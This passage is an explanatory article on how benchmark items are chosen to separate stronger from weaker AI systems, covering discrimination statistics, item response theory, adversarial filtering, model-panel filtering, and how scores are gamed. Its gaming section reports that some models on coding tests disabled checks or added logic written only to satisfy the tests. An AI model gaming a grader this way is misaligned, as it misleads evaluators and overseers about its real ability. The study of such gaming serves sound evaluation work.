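# Choosing test items that separate stronger from weaker AI systems, and how such items are gamed

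## How a test item separates stronger systems from weaker ones

An AI benchmark, or evaluation suite, is a collection of tasks that researchers and developers use to compare AI systems. Each question or task that gets its own score is an item, such as a multiple-choice question in chemistry or a programming problem with hidden tests. A system's result on the suite is usually the share of items it gets right. MMLU, a large general-knowledge test from 2020, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

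Some items contribute much more to a comparison than others. If every system answers a question correctly, or every system gets it wrong, designers could delete it without changing the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every score. So designers often run candidate items on existing systems first and keep those on which the systems differ. This saves money, since running a strong model on thousands of items is expensive, and it delays saturation, the state in which the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. Most of the statistics for choosing items this way come from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, where researchers have spent about a century selecting questions for school and professional exams.

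The method has drawbacks. The choice of items depends on which systems the designers happened to try. Selection can keep, or even favor, an item with a wrong answer key (the answer recorded as correct). A small set of well-chosen items is also a convenient target for a developer who cares more about raising the score than improving the system.

### Three items and ten systems

Test designers choose items using a response matrix, a table with one row per system and one column per item. A 1 means the system got the item right, and a 0 means it did not. Suppose a designer runs ten systems on an established test of twenty items and on three new candidate items, A, B and C. The results below are invented.

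| System | Score on the 20 established items | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest statistic is an item's pass rate, the share of systems that get it right. It is 0.5 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.5 for C. The pass rate therefore doesn't distinguish A from C, although mostly strong systems pass A and mostly weak ones pass C.

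The discrimination index captures the difference. *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, a 2026 study of a dentistry exam, gives it as D = (U − L)/n, where U is the number of correct answers in the top-scoring group, L is the number in the bottom-scoring group, and n is the size of each group. A convention that goes back to the psychologist Truman Kelley puts 27% of the test-takers in each group and leaves out the middle 46%. With ten systems, 27% is 2.7, which rounds to three. All of the top three pass A and none of the bottom three do, so D = (3 − 0)/3 = 1. For B it is (3 − 3)/3 = 0, and for C it is (1 − 3)/3 = −0.67.

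D runs from −1 to 1. *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions*, a study of exams for senior medical students, uses a common set of cut-offs: above 0.4 is excellent, 0.3 to 0.39 good, 0.2 to 0.29 acceptable, and 0 to 0.19 poor. With only three systems in each group, these grades mean little because one lucky answer changes D by about 0.33.

The item-rest correlation uses every row of the matrix. It is the correlation between the 0s and 1s in an item's column and the systems' scores on the rest of the test, here the twenty established items. It equals the difference between the two groups' average scores (passing minus failing), multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the item's pass rate, and divided by the standard deviation of all the scores, which is 5.74 here. Systems that pass A average 14.6 and systems that fail it average 5.4, so the correlation is 9.2 × 0.5 / 5.74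 = 0.80. For C the averages are 7 and 13, and the correlation is −0.52. Every system passes B, so its correlation is undefined.

| | Pass rate | Discrimination index D | Item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Item B | 1.0 | 0 | undefined |
| Item C | 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.52 |

Item A is correlated with the rest of the test, rather than the full total, because an item always correlates with itself. Including A in the total would raise its correlation from 0.80 to 0.83, and the increase would be larger on a shorter test.

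### When weaker systems do better

A designer who finds an item like C should suspect the item before drawing any conclusion about the systems. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Nearly everyone in AI evaluation assumes, by reporting a single average score, that the average sums up what the test reveals about a system. Taken strictly, this implies that one underlying ability drives the answers to all the items, and that a system with more of it is more likely to pass each one. Every item should then correlate positively with the total score. If one does not, either the item or the assumption is faulty.

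The item usually seems to be at fault. Truong and colleagues took nine benchmarks, used a related statistic (the average correlation of an item with all the others) to flag fifty suspicious items in each, and had experts check them. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the fifty had real flaws. Some had a wrong answer key, and some were ambiguous. Others were graded incorrectly by the automatic grader. On a sum about popsicles and ice cream bars, for example, it marked "$7" right and "$7.00" wrong. One item in a safety test used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds did better. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) calls this last kind of flaw construct misalignment, meaning that the item draws on some skill or quirk that the test isn't supposed to measure.

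Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a much larger matrix, with 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. They ranked the items from the lowest item-rest correlation upwards. Excluding items on which either answer was defensible, 98% of the first hundred and 88% of the first two hundred had a wrong key. They also built a more elaborate indicator, which compares two fitted curves for each item, one in which stronger models are more likely to match the key and one in which they are less likely. Of the first two hundred items ranked this way, 95% had a wrong key. In one item they found, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The key gives 150, and the right answer, 240, is not among the options. The percentages deserve some caution, because another language model, GPT-5.4,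 decided which keys were wrong after reading strong models' arguments on both sides, and people checked only the items at the top of the list.

Sound items can also have negative values. If a test mixes unrelated skills, systems that lead on most of it may trail on a few good questions. Land and Bikel describe another case, in which weak models guess roughly at random while strong ones choose the same tempting wrong option. They saw this pattern in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions for which experts wrote wrong options designed to be tempting. Their indicator flagged six of its 165 items as apparent errors, although they had assumed that all of its keys were correct. Because the models' answers alone cannot show whether a flagged item is faulty or sound, they recommend having people review the flagged items.

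Faulty items can badly distort a ranking when most systems score near the top of the scale. About 5% of the items in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, are invalid. Truong and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the test was revised and second from the top afterwards.

### The two-parameter model

The pass rate and D describe one particular matrix. Item response theory (IRT) goes a step further and models the chance that a given system passes a given item. Land and Bikel trace its two-parameter logistic form to a 1968 chapter by the statistician Allan Birnbaum:

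P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination. Analysts often fix the scale so that the systems under test have an average ability of zero and a standard deviation of one. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is 0.5, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a system has an even chance of passing it. The curve of P against θ is S-shaped, and a sets its steepness in the middle.

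If two systems have abilities θ = 1 and θ = −1, the stronger passes an item with difficulty zero and a = 2 with probability 0.88, and the weaker passes it with probability 0.12. On an item of the same difficulty with a = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so a single answer is not much better than a coin toss for telling the systems apart. Real exam questions can closely follow the steep pattern of the a = 2 item. The documentation of Lertap, a program for analysing exam results, gives an example from a test of 2,904 students, divided into five groups by total score. On one question, 14% of the lowest group and 96% of the highest answered correctly, and the percentage rose steadily across the groups in between.

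IRT also puts a number on how much an answer narrows down the estimate of a system's ability. This is the item's information, and in the two-parameter model it equals

a²P(1 − P)

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer formula that allows for lucky guesses and for items that even an excellent system sometimes fails. Without those two allowances, it reduces to this one. The total information in a test is the sum of the information from each item, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that total.

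An item's information is a²P(1 − P), so at a given P it grows with the square of the discrimination, a. At P = 0.5, the factor P(1 − P) is 0.25. An item with a = 2 therefore carries 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit of information, while an item with a = 0.5 carries 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so it takes sixteen of the flatter items to match the steep one. The main argument for choosing items by discrimination is that a short test of good items can give as much information as a long test of mediocre ones.

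The steep item's advantage holds only near its own difficulty. For a system two units above b, the steep item provides 0.071 units of information and the flat one 0.049, so the ratio falls from sixteen to about one and a half. At three units, the flat item provides more, 0.037 against 0.010. A designer who picks the steepest items for today's systems gets a test that is very efficient now but may quickly lose its ability to separate systems as they improve.

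### Hard is not the same as discriminating

A hard item has a low pass rate, while a discriminating item is one that stronger systems pass clearly more often than weaker ones. Pass rate alone doesn't show whether an item discriminates. Item C above has the same pass rate as item A, but weaker systems pass it more often than stronger ones. Extreme hardness also limits discrimination. If only one of ten systems passes an item, D cannot exceed 0.33, and if none does, D is zero.

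Zhou and colleagues compared eleven well-known benchmarks by the average properties of their items, and the rankings for difficulty and discrimination again differed. GPQA Diamond ranked third for difficulty and last for discrimination. TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems that require theorems, ranked first for difficulty and tenth for discrimination. GSM8K, one of the easier benchmarks, ranked second for discrimination but last for information, because most of the models had abilities well above the difficulty of its items. GPQA Diamond ranked first for information despite its flat curves, because its difficulty was close to the models' abilities. These rankings rest on only twelve models, most of them from around 2024, so the exact places deserve little weight, but the overall pattern matches what the formula predicts.

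An item that every system fails doesn't separate systems today, but it may do so later. Suppose its discrimination is 2, its difficulty is 4, and the best current system has an ability of 1.5. That system passes about once in 150 attempts, so in a matrix with one attempt per system, the item's column will very probably be all zeros. A later system with an ability of 4 would pass half the time, and the same item, unchanged, would then be as informative as it can be. The Lertap documentation makes the same point about the last three questions of its example exam, which were probably too difficult for the students who sat it but might have worked well with a more proficient group.

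When every system fails an item, the scores look the same whether the item is too hard or broken. Land and Bikel found 27 items that every general-purpose model in their panel got wrong, and reviewed them by hand. They attributed 22 to a wrong answer key and the other five to a choice between two acceptable answers, so none was simply too hard for the models. Most of these items came from tests in which a model picks the better of two responses to a fairly ordinary request, so the share of failures caused by real difficulty would surely be higher on a test of research-level science. Still, the fact that every system fails an item is weak evidence that the item is good. For the same reason, a failure filter, which keeps an item only if one or more models get it wrong, tends to collect faulty items along with difficult ones.

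How well an item discriminates depends on both the item and the systems tested, as with items that all systems fail. If only Systems 1 to 4 took the three invented items, all four would pass A, and its results would look exactly like B's. If only Systems 7 to 10 took them, all four would fail A. Zhou and colleagues added four weak models to their eight strong ones for this reason, since strong models alone would solve most items and hide the differences between those items. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, with an update every quarter. Few designers of a new test have that many results, and estimates from small panels are unreliable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning More from Less* that with about ten models, many quite different items become indistinguishable.

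### A selection in practice

Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, nevertheless used only ten models. Their organisation, Fab AI, wants to know whether language models are fit to help teach young children to read in languages such as Kiswahili, and the benchmark covers facts about a language that such teaching relies on. In one item, the model must say how many consonant sounds the letters d and h together stand for in the written word *fedha*. The answer is one. Language models drafted the items from curricula, teachers' guides and pupils' books. The screening panel, the models whose answers decided which drafts to keep, came from four companies and ranged from the small Ministral 3 8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

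For Kiswahili, the team started with 307 candidates and kept 150. It removed 85 because all ten models passed them, and nine because the software could not read at least one model's answer and the selection needed a result for every model on every item. It cut the other 63 by weighing difficulty, discrimination and an even spread over topics and school grades. The English candidates were much easier for the models. All ten passed 217 of the 377, seven were unreadable, and the team kept 140 of the remaining 153. The English selection therefore did little to favor the most discriminating items beyond removing those that every model passed.

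Items that no model passed stayed in the set and were flagged for the human reviewers, which seems the right policy because such items often turn out to be broken. Reviewers then read every item and dropped or corrected some, leaving 135 in Kiswahili and 137 in English. Many of the later Kiswahili corrections added valid answers that were missing from the answer key.

Lelièvre and colleagues ran two checks on the selection. In both languages, the models had the same order on the selected items as on the full pool. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing an item that all ten panel models pass takes one point from each of them and cannot change their order. In English, only a handful of the removals could have changed it.

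The other check tested how much the selection depended on the panel. The team repeated the selection with eight of the ten models, leaving out each of the 45 possible pairs in turn. On average, an item from the Kiswahili set was selected again in 89% of the runs, and an item from the English set in 90%. So the selection did not depend on one or two particular models. The check cannot show which items would have been selected with a quite different panel, because any two reruns share at least six models.

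The selection reduced coverage. Kiswahili items on pragmatics and discourse, already few, fell by 80%, and the pre-primary items disappeared. The resulting test also doesn't separate the leaders in English, where the best models miss one item in 137 while the weakest of the 119 models scores 27%. This hardly matters for the authors, who mainly wanted to know how far behind the small, cheap models are. The test shows this clearly, with the best model small enough for a phone or tablet scoring 92% in English and 52% in Kiswahili.

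### Gaming

Gaming means raising a test score without equally improving the ability the designers want to measure. It can happen in several ways, not always deliberately.

The most obvious way to game a test is to train on its items. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data, often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the same web on which researchers publish benchmarks. To prevent it, Lelièvre and colleagues released only twenty items per language and kept the rest private as a held-out set. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato argue in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) that keeping items private prevents only one of five kinds of contamination, exposure to the items themselves. A model may still have been trained on the documents the designers used to write the items, which could easily happen with published curricula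 and schoolbooks. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the test is meant to measure. Training on a Kiswahili grammar is ordinary learning if the test measures knowledge of facts about Kiswahili, but remembering the source is a shortcut if the test measures reasoning.

Training on close copies of test items also raises scores, and filters that look for matching strings of words miss these copies. Angulo and colleagues count a paraphrase or translation of an item as exposure to the item, because keeping the original private would have prevented it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports controlled experiments that trained models on items with the same meaning as test items but different wording. Accuracy on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories, rose by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed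 flat. If the training had improved reasoning in general, accuracy on the control should have risen as well.

A developer can also build many variants of a system without changing the training data, and report the one that scores best. Suppose ten variants each have a true pass rate of 70% on a test of 100 items. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and if their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score around 77% on average. Variants of one system tend to fail the same items, so the gain would be smaller in practice, but it would require no improvement in ability.

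The remaining route is to exploit the grader. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that some models taking coding tests disabled checks in the code or added logic written only to satisfy the particular tests. It calls this grader gaming and distinguishes it from solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer during the test, for example by looking up a walkthrough online. Angulo and colleagues separate the two by whether the trick changes what information the system has about the answer or only how the grader treats it. They need different remedies, because cutting off internet access does not fix a bad grader.

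Items with a wrong key can help detect scores that don't come from ability alone. A system that earned its score by ability should match a wrong key no more often than its peers do. Land and Bikel studied reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the keys that their method had flagged as wrong, against 38% for comparable models. They suggest that accidental contamination or too much tuning towards that kind of benchmark could explain the gap. Without access to the training data, they could not tell which, or rule out that the model had picked up the same bad habits as the people who wrote the keys.

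## HellaSwag and a Ukrainian judges' exam: filtering items against one model

The smallest screening panel is a single model. Designers of language tests began filtering items this way in the late 2010s, mainly to remove shortcuts, which are clues that give away the right answer to a system that hasn't done the task. People who write wrong options for multiple-choice questions tend to leave such clues without noticing. For instance, the wrong options may be slightly shorter than the right one or use certain words more often. A model trained on thousands of these items can learn the clues and score well while ignoring the question.

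### Adversarial filtering in SWAG and HellaSwag

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, proposed a remedy that they called adversarial filtering. SWAG has 113,000 items, which they built from video captions. In one item a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and the model must choose what she does next from four endings. The right ending comes from the caption that really followed (she sets her fingers on the keys), and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The filter improves the wrong endings in four steps:

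1. The language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each item, and the program attaches nine of them to the item.
2. The program splits the items at random and trains a filter model on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other 20%, it looks for wrong endings that the filter model correctly rates below the real one. It replaces two of these in each item with endings from the pool that the filter model finds more convincing.
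4. It makes a new random split and repeats the process until the filter model's accuracy stops falling.

SWAG's filter model combined four small networks that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance during filtering. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and wrong endings that were too plausible. The dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents an item.

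At release, five crowd workers voting together scored 88% and the best model scored 59.2%. Two months later, *BERT* (2018) presented a Google language model that beat that model by 27.1 percentage points, almost matching the crowd workers.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated the reason in *HellaSwag*. BERT still scored 74.8% when shown only the four endings, against 86.7% with the context. The endings evidently contained clues that the four small networks had missed. The team then reran the filter on SWAG's machine-written endings using BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT. Its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the older language model that wrote those endings produced text too unlike human prose for any choice of endings to hide the difference. With endings written by GPT, a newer OpenAI model, BERT-Large's accuracy dropped below 30%.

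HellaSwag therefore used GPT as the writer and BERT-Large as the filter, and added longer items from the how-to site WikiHow. On the finished set of 70,000 items, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. Every other model did worse, even though the items had been filtered against BERT-Large. To estimate how a stronger model would do, Zellers and colleagues also filtered the WikiHow items with the smaller BERT-Base and gave them to BERT-Large, which has about three times as many parameters. BERT-Large scored 63%, and they concluded that a stronger model alone would not be enough to solve the test. Extrapolating from the models of 2019, they estimated that reaching human-level performance would take a billion GPU-hours of training unless algorithms improved.

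Results in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) imply that Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model from 2024, scores about 92% on HellaSwag. The benchmark therefore took at most about five years to come close to saturation, against two months for SWAG. The results also imply that Qwen scores about 70% with the context hidden, not far below BERT's score on SWAG from the endings alone. When Chizhov and colleagues deleted the question text, an average of 68% of answers stayed the same across the models they tested. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash review the items, and it found utterly implausible wording in the wrong endings of 85% of them, although those endings had fooled BERT-Large. Some models may have seen the items in training, but memorised answer keys would not explain why models often repeated their wrong answers too when the question text was missing.

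### Deleting items, and writing them against a model

Adversarial filtering in this form needs a machine that can write hundreds of spare endings. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a lighter version, AFLite, which deletes items from an existing dataset. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) worked out the theory and tested it on several datasets. AFLite first uses a language model to convert every item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the dataset, and has each one predict the answers to the items it did not see. An item's predictability score is the share of predictions for it that are right. AFLite deletes the most predictable items and repeats the process on the rest until too few items score above a set threshold or the dataset reaches its target size.

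Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, replaced the program with people. Their test covers natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A crowd worker wrote a statement, saw the model's answer immediately, and kept trying until the model answered incorrectly or the attempts ran out (five in the first round, ten in later rounds). Other workers then checked the statements that the model had answered incorrectly. Humanity's Last Exam later applied a similar filter to questions written by experts.

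The work ran in three rounds. The first targeted BERT, and the other two targeted a group of models based on RoBERTa, a stronger successor. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa on each round's test items after both were trained on the same two ordinary NLI datasets. Random guessing would score 33%.

| | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
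|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT scores zero on the first test set because that set contains only items it got wrong. On MNLI, one of the ordinary datasets, RoBERTa leads BERT by about four points, 90.8% to 86.7%. On the adversarial test sets, RoBERTa leads by 48 points in the round aimed at BERT and trails in both rounds aimed at RoBERTa. A reader who saw only one of these columns would badly misjudge how the two models compare.

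### One model's weaknesses, or everyone's shortcuts

Bowman and Dahl (2021) made the general case against such tests in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, arguing that items current models fail are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can do well on a filtered test by making fewer errors than the filter model or just by making different ones, because the test leaves out items that the filter model got right. A developer could game the test this way without seeing any of its items, for example by avoiding the filter model's training data so that the two models make different mistakes. Filtering also removes whole skills that the filter model has mastered, so a later model that lacked one of them would lose no points.

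Bowman and Dahl preferred to fix the underlying problems directly, with better-designed items, more careful labels and much larger tests. They estimated that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions.

The reply is that filters remove real shortcuts, which matter whichever model one tests. Le Bras and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence. First, filtering SNLI, a standard natural language inference dataset, with AFLite lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. A version of RoBERTa given only the second sentence of each pair fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter had removed many items that a model could answer from that sentence alone. Second, they trained RoBERTa on a filtered third of SNLI and tested it on HANS, a dataset that tests whether models rely on overlapping words and similar cues. It beat a copy trained on all of SNLI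 in each of HANS's three categories, by 6, 18 and 17 points. On two other diagnostic sets, the results were about equal. If the filter had removed only harmless quirks, training on a third of the data should have made the model worse.

This evidence is incomplete because RoBERTa was both the filter and the model that improved. People's accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter had deleted some items that were simply easy or kept too many unclear ones.

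In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, ran the experiment needed to address the dispute. They took four datasets, two for NLI and two for commonsense questions, and filtered only the evaluation items. They used eighteen models in turn as the filter, from a tiny one to the best of the time, and tested all eighteen on every filtered set.

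Scores fell for all models, and stronger filters generally lowered them further. The main exceptions were the very weakest models, which scored slightly higher against strong filters than against weak ones. The overall drop is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, because a filter built on one model would hardly have lowered the others' scores if each model's weaknesses were unique to it.

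The filtered NLI sets were nevertheless poor at comparing models. On the full MNLI set, the models scored from 60% to 91%. When the strongest models were used for filtering, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on both NLI datasets, where chance is 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the filter. On the two commonsense datasets, stronger models still tended to score higher, but the exact order again depended on the filter. Phang and colleagues note that some reordering is expected when every model scores near chance, because a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

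A base model is a pretrained network that developers then train further for a particular task. When the filter and the tested model came from the same base, the tested model nearly always dropped in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose. Chance does not explain this, because random reshuffling would have moved some of the weaker models up. The team had trained the filter and the tested model as separate copies, so their shared weaknesses must have come from the base. Bowman and Dahl had warned of this bias, which is large enough to spoil a comparison between closely matched models.

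The experiment also shows that people agreed less on the items the strongest filter kept. Five people had labelled each NLI item. On average, 88.5% of them agreed on the label in the full MNLI set, but only 73.2% did on the items left by that filter. It probably kept faulty items along with hard ones, as filters that select items a model gets wrong tend to do.

### The Ukrainian judges' exam

Those experiments used models that are now very old. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, August 2026, extended in November) repeated the basic idea with current models. Its questions come from a bank of 11,990 four-option questions, with official answers, that Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published in July 2024 for candidates to the appellate courts. One question is about what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday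 transactions", and one of the wrong options is "perform various everyday transactions". A reader who knows the civil code can spot the genuine legal phrase without seeing the question.

Ovcharov wanted to delete the items that a model could answer from the options alone. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, each item's four options without the question and asked which was most likely to be correct. He did this eight times per item, shuffling the options each time. Haiku scored 0.383, against 0.25 for guessing. Its successes were concentrated in a minority of items, including 1,419 that it got right all eight times. Guessing would produce 0.2 such items on average. A text search through Ukrainian legislation scored only 0.128, so the right options did not stand out just because they quoted statutes.

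The filter rejected every item that Haiku got right at least five times out of eight, a score that random guessing would reach 2.7% of the time. It also rejected nine items with too few readable answers, leaving 8,128. In a separate run on these items, again with the question hidden, Haiku scored 0.204. This is below chance because the filter had kept many items on which Haiku tended to pick a particular wrong option. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model that was not used in the filtering, scored 0.515 on the same items, also with the questions hidden.

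A raw score of this kind can mislead, because many models favour one answer position. Among the 8,128 items, the key is at A in 29.0%, at B in 24.5%, at C in 24.1% and at D in 22.3%. A model that always answered A would score 0.290 without reading anything. Ovcharov therefore calculates what each model would earn from its habit alone. He multiplies the share of its answers at each position by the share of keys there, and adds up the four products:

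habit score = q_A k_A + q_B k_B + q_C k_C + q_D k_D

q is the share of the model's answers at a position, and k is the share of keys at that position. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, answers A on 92% of items. Those answers contribute 0.92 × 0.290 = 0.267, and its other answers add about 0.02, for a habit score of 0.287. Its actual score of 0.292 is only 0.005 higher, so the content of the options adds almost nothing to its score. Small discrepancies in the table come from rounding.

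| Model | Score with question hidden | Habit score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.493 | 0.253 | +0.240 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | 0.244 | +0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.274 | 0.243 | +0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 |

Of the eighteen models not used in the filtering, only the first four in the table have a large excess. The other fourteen have an excess of 0.031 or less.

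A second check on 400 of the items needs no estimate of habit. Ovcharov moved the key to each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy with the key at a given position equals the rate at which it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to one. The sum was 2.01 for GPT-5.6 and 1.43 for Sonnet 4.6. For Amazon's Nova Pro it was 1.09, which is not clearly different from one. Sonnet reads the options but also strongly favours the last position, scoring 0.12 with the key at A and 0.65 with the key at D.

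The models may also have memorized items from the bank, which had been public for two years. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, a task that knowing the law would not help with. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the bank. But with the question hidden, they did no better on the items they could reproduce than on the others, so memory is an unlikely explanation for those two models. Ovcharov did not run this test on GPT-5.6, which has the largest excess.

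The reply to Bowman and Dahl holds up only partly here. The filter did find shortcuts that many models share. On a sample of 200 rejected items, eleven of the twelve outside models in the first round of tests scored between 0.52 and 0.79 with the question hidden. Weighting these scores and those on the kept items by the size of each set gives a rough estimate for the unfiltered bank. By that estimate, filtering lowered Nova Pro's score from about 0.37 to 0.23, removing its whole advantage over guessing. It lowered GPT-5.6's from about 0.60 to 0.515, removing only a quarter of its advantage. Filtering with a small model therefore mostly protected the test against models of similar strength. Much the same had happened with SWAG and BERT.

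The kept items separate the leading models better when the question is visible. GPT-5.6 scores 0.960 and Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.905 on the rejected items, compared with 0.958 and 0.740 on the kept ones. Some of this gap may arise because GPT-5.6 is better at picking the right option from the options alone. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the exam should measure. Recognising the genuine phrase in the item about children takes legal knowledge, but it doesn't show that a candidate can apply the law to the question asked. Nobody has tested how Ukrainian lawyers would do with the questions hidden, so it is unclear how far this ability is specific to models.

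The results also hint at the bias towards the filter's own weaknesses, because models whose blind choices matched Haiku's more often tended to lose more from the filtering. The correlation is 0.89 over twelve models but falls to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, so this is much weaker evidence than the shared-base effect that Phang and colleagues found.

Rewriting the options did not solve the problem either. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in about 200 items with correct answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. With the question hidden, Sonnet's score fell from 0.386 to 0.168, well below chance. A system that learned to avoid its first choice could exploit that just as easily. A different format worked in the four-option part of LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, where the options only point to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii". With the question hidden,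 GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.228, close to the 0.25 expected by chance.

For question banks whose answer options must be full statements, Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will survive. MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard also used more than one model. Phang and colleagues thought a varied panel might spread the penalty more fairly, but they did not expect it to fix the surplus of items on which people disagree, because that surplus had appeared whichever model they used as the filter.

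## MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard: filtering items against a panel of models

When designers screen items with several models, they usually remove an item as too easy if at least a set number of the models answer it correctly.

Most leading models had scored 86% to 87% on MMLU, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, used such a rule to build a harder successor. They ran eight small open models on the old questions and dropped every question that more than four of them answered correctly. The eight were four versions of Meta's Llama 2 (7B and 13B, each with and without chat training), Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and two versions of Yi-6B. The rule removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions, or 42%. If the models had all guessed independently, it would have removed about 2.7%.

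BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python programming tasks that draw on many software libraries, and BigCodeBench-Hard is a subset of 148 of them. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, list three conditions for inclusion in the subset. A task must need more than two libraries, have a solution longer than the average of 426 tokens, and be solved by fewer than half of the evaluated models. An item that exactly half the panel solves is therefore excluded from BigCodeBench-Hard, whereas MMLU-Pro would keep it.

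Both rules select items for difficulty rather than for how well they separate models. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) reports that all the models it tested failed the same 76 of the 148 hard tasks and solved the same 14. Only the remaining 58 separated the models at all, and the models' failure rates all fell between 68% and 77%. Neither published rule sets a lower limit on the pass rate. *LIME* (2024), a test for models that read images, removed items that at least six of its ten panel models passed. It also sent every item that none of them passed to GPT-4V and then to human reviewers, to remove broken items.

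Wang and colleagues had experts review the 8,051 MMLU questions that their filter kept. The experts recorded 350 wrong answers and 385 bad questions, such as ones that needed a missing picture. Together that is about 9% of the questions, if none was counted twice. Nobody reviewed the discarded questions in the same way, so the figure doesn't show how much the filter raised the share of faulty questions.

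The filter also changed the subject mix. It removed 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions, which raised the share of mathematics from 7.6% to 11.1%. The finished test separated the leading models more than MMLU did. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about two points on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro. But Wang and colleagues had also added new questions and raised the number of options from four to ten, so the wider gap can't be attributed to the filter alone.

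### Why a vote cannot help the voter

When a model is on the panel used to filter items, its results affect which items it will later be tested on. Suppose a panel has four models, A, B, C and D, and the filter keeps an item when fewer than two of them pass it. A's result makes no difference if none of the other three passes the item, since it is kept either way, or if two or three of them pass, since it is removed either way. If exactly one of them passes, the item is kept if A fails it and removed if A passes it.

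The invented results below compare A with E, a model outside the panel. The last two columns show what happens to each item when A is on the panel and when E replaces A.

| Item | Passes among B, C and D | A | E | With A voting | With E voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | pass | pass | kept | kept |
| 2 | 0 | fail | fail | kept | kept |
| 3 | 1 | pass | fail | dropped | kept |
| 4 | 1 | fail | pass | kept | dropped |
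| 5 | 1 | fail | fail | kept | kept |
| 6 | 1 | pass | pass | dropped | dropped |
| 7 | 2 | pass | pass | dropped | dropped |
| 8 | 3 | pass | pass | dropped | dropped |

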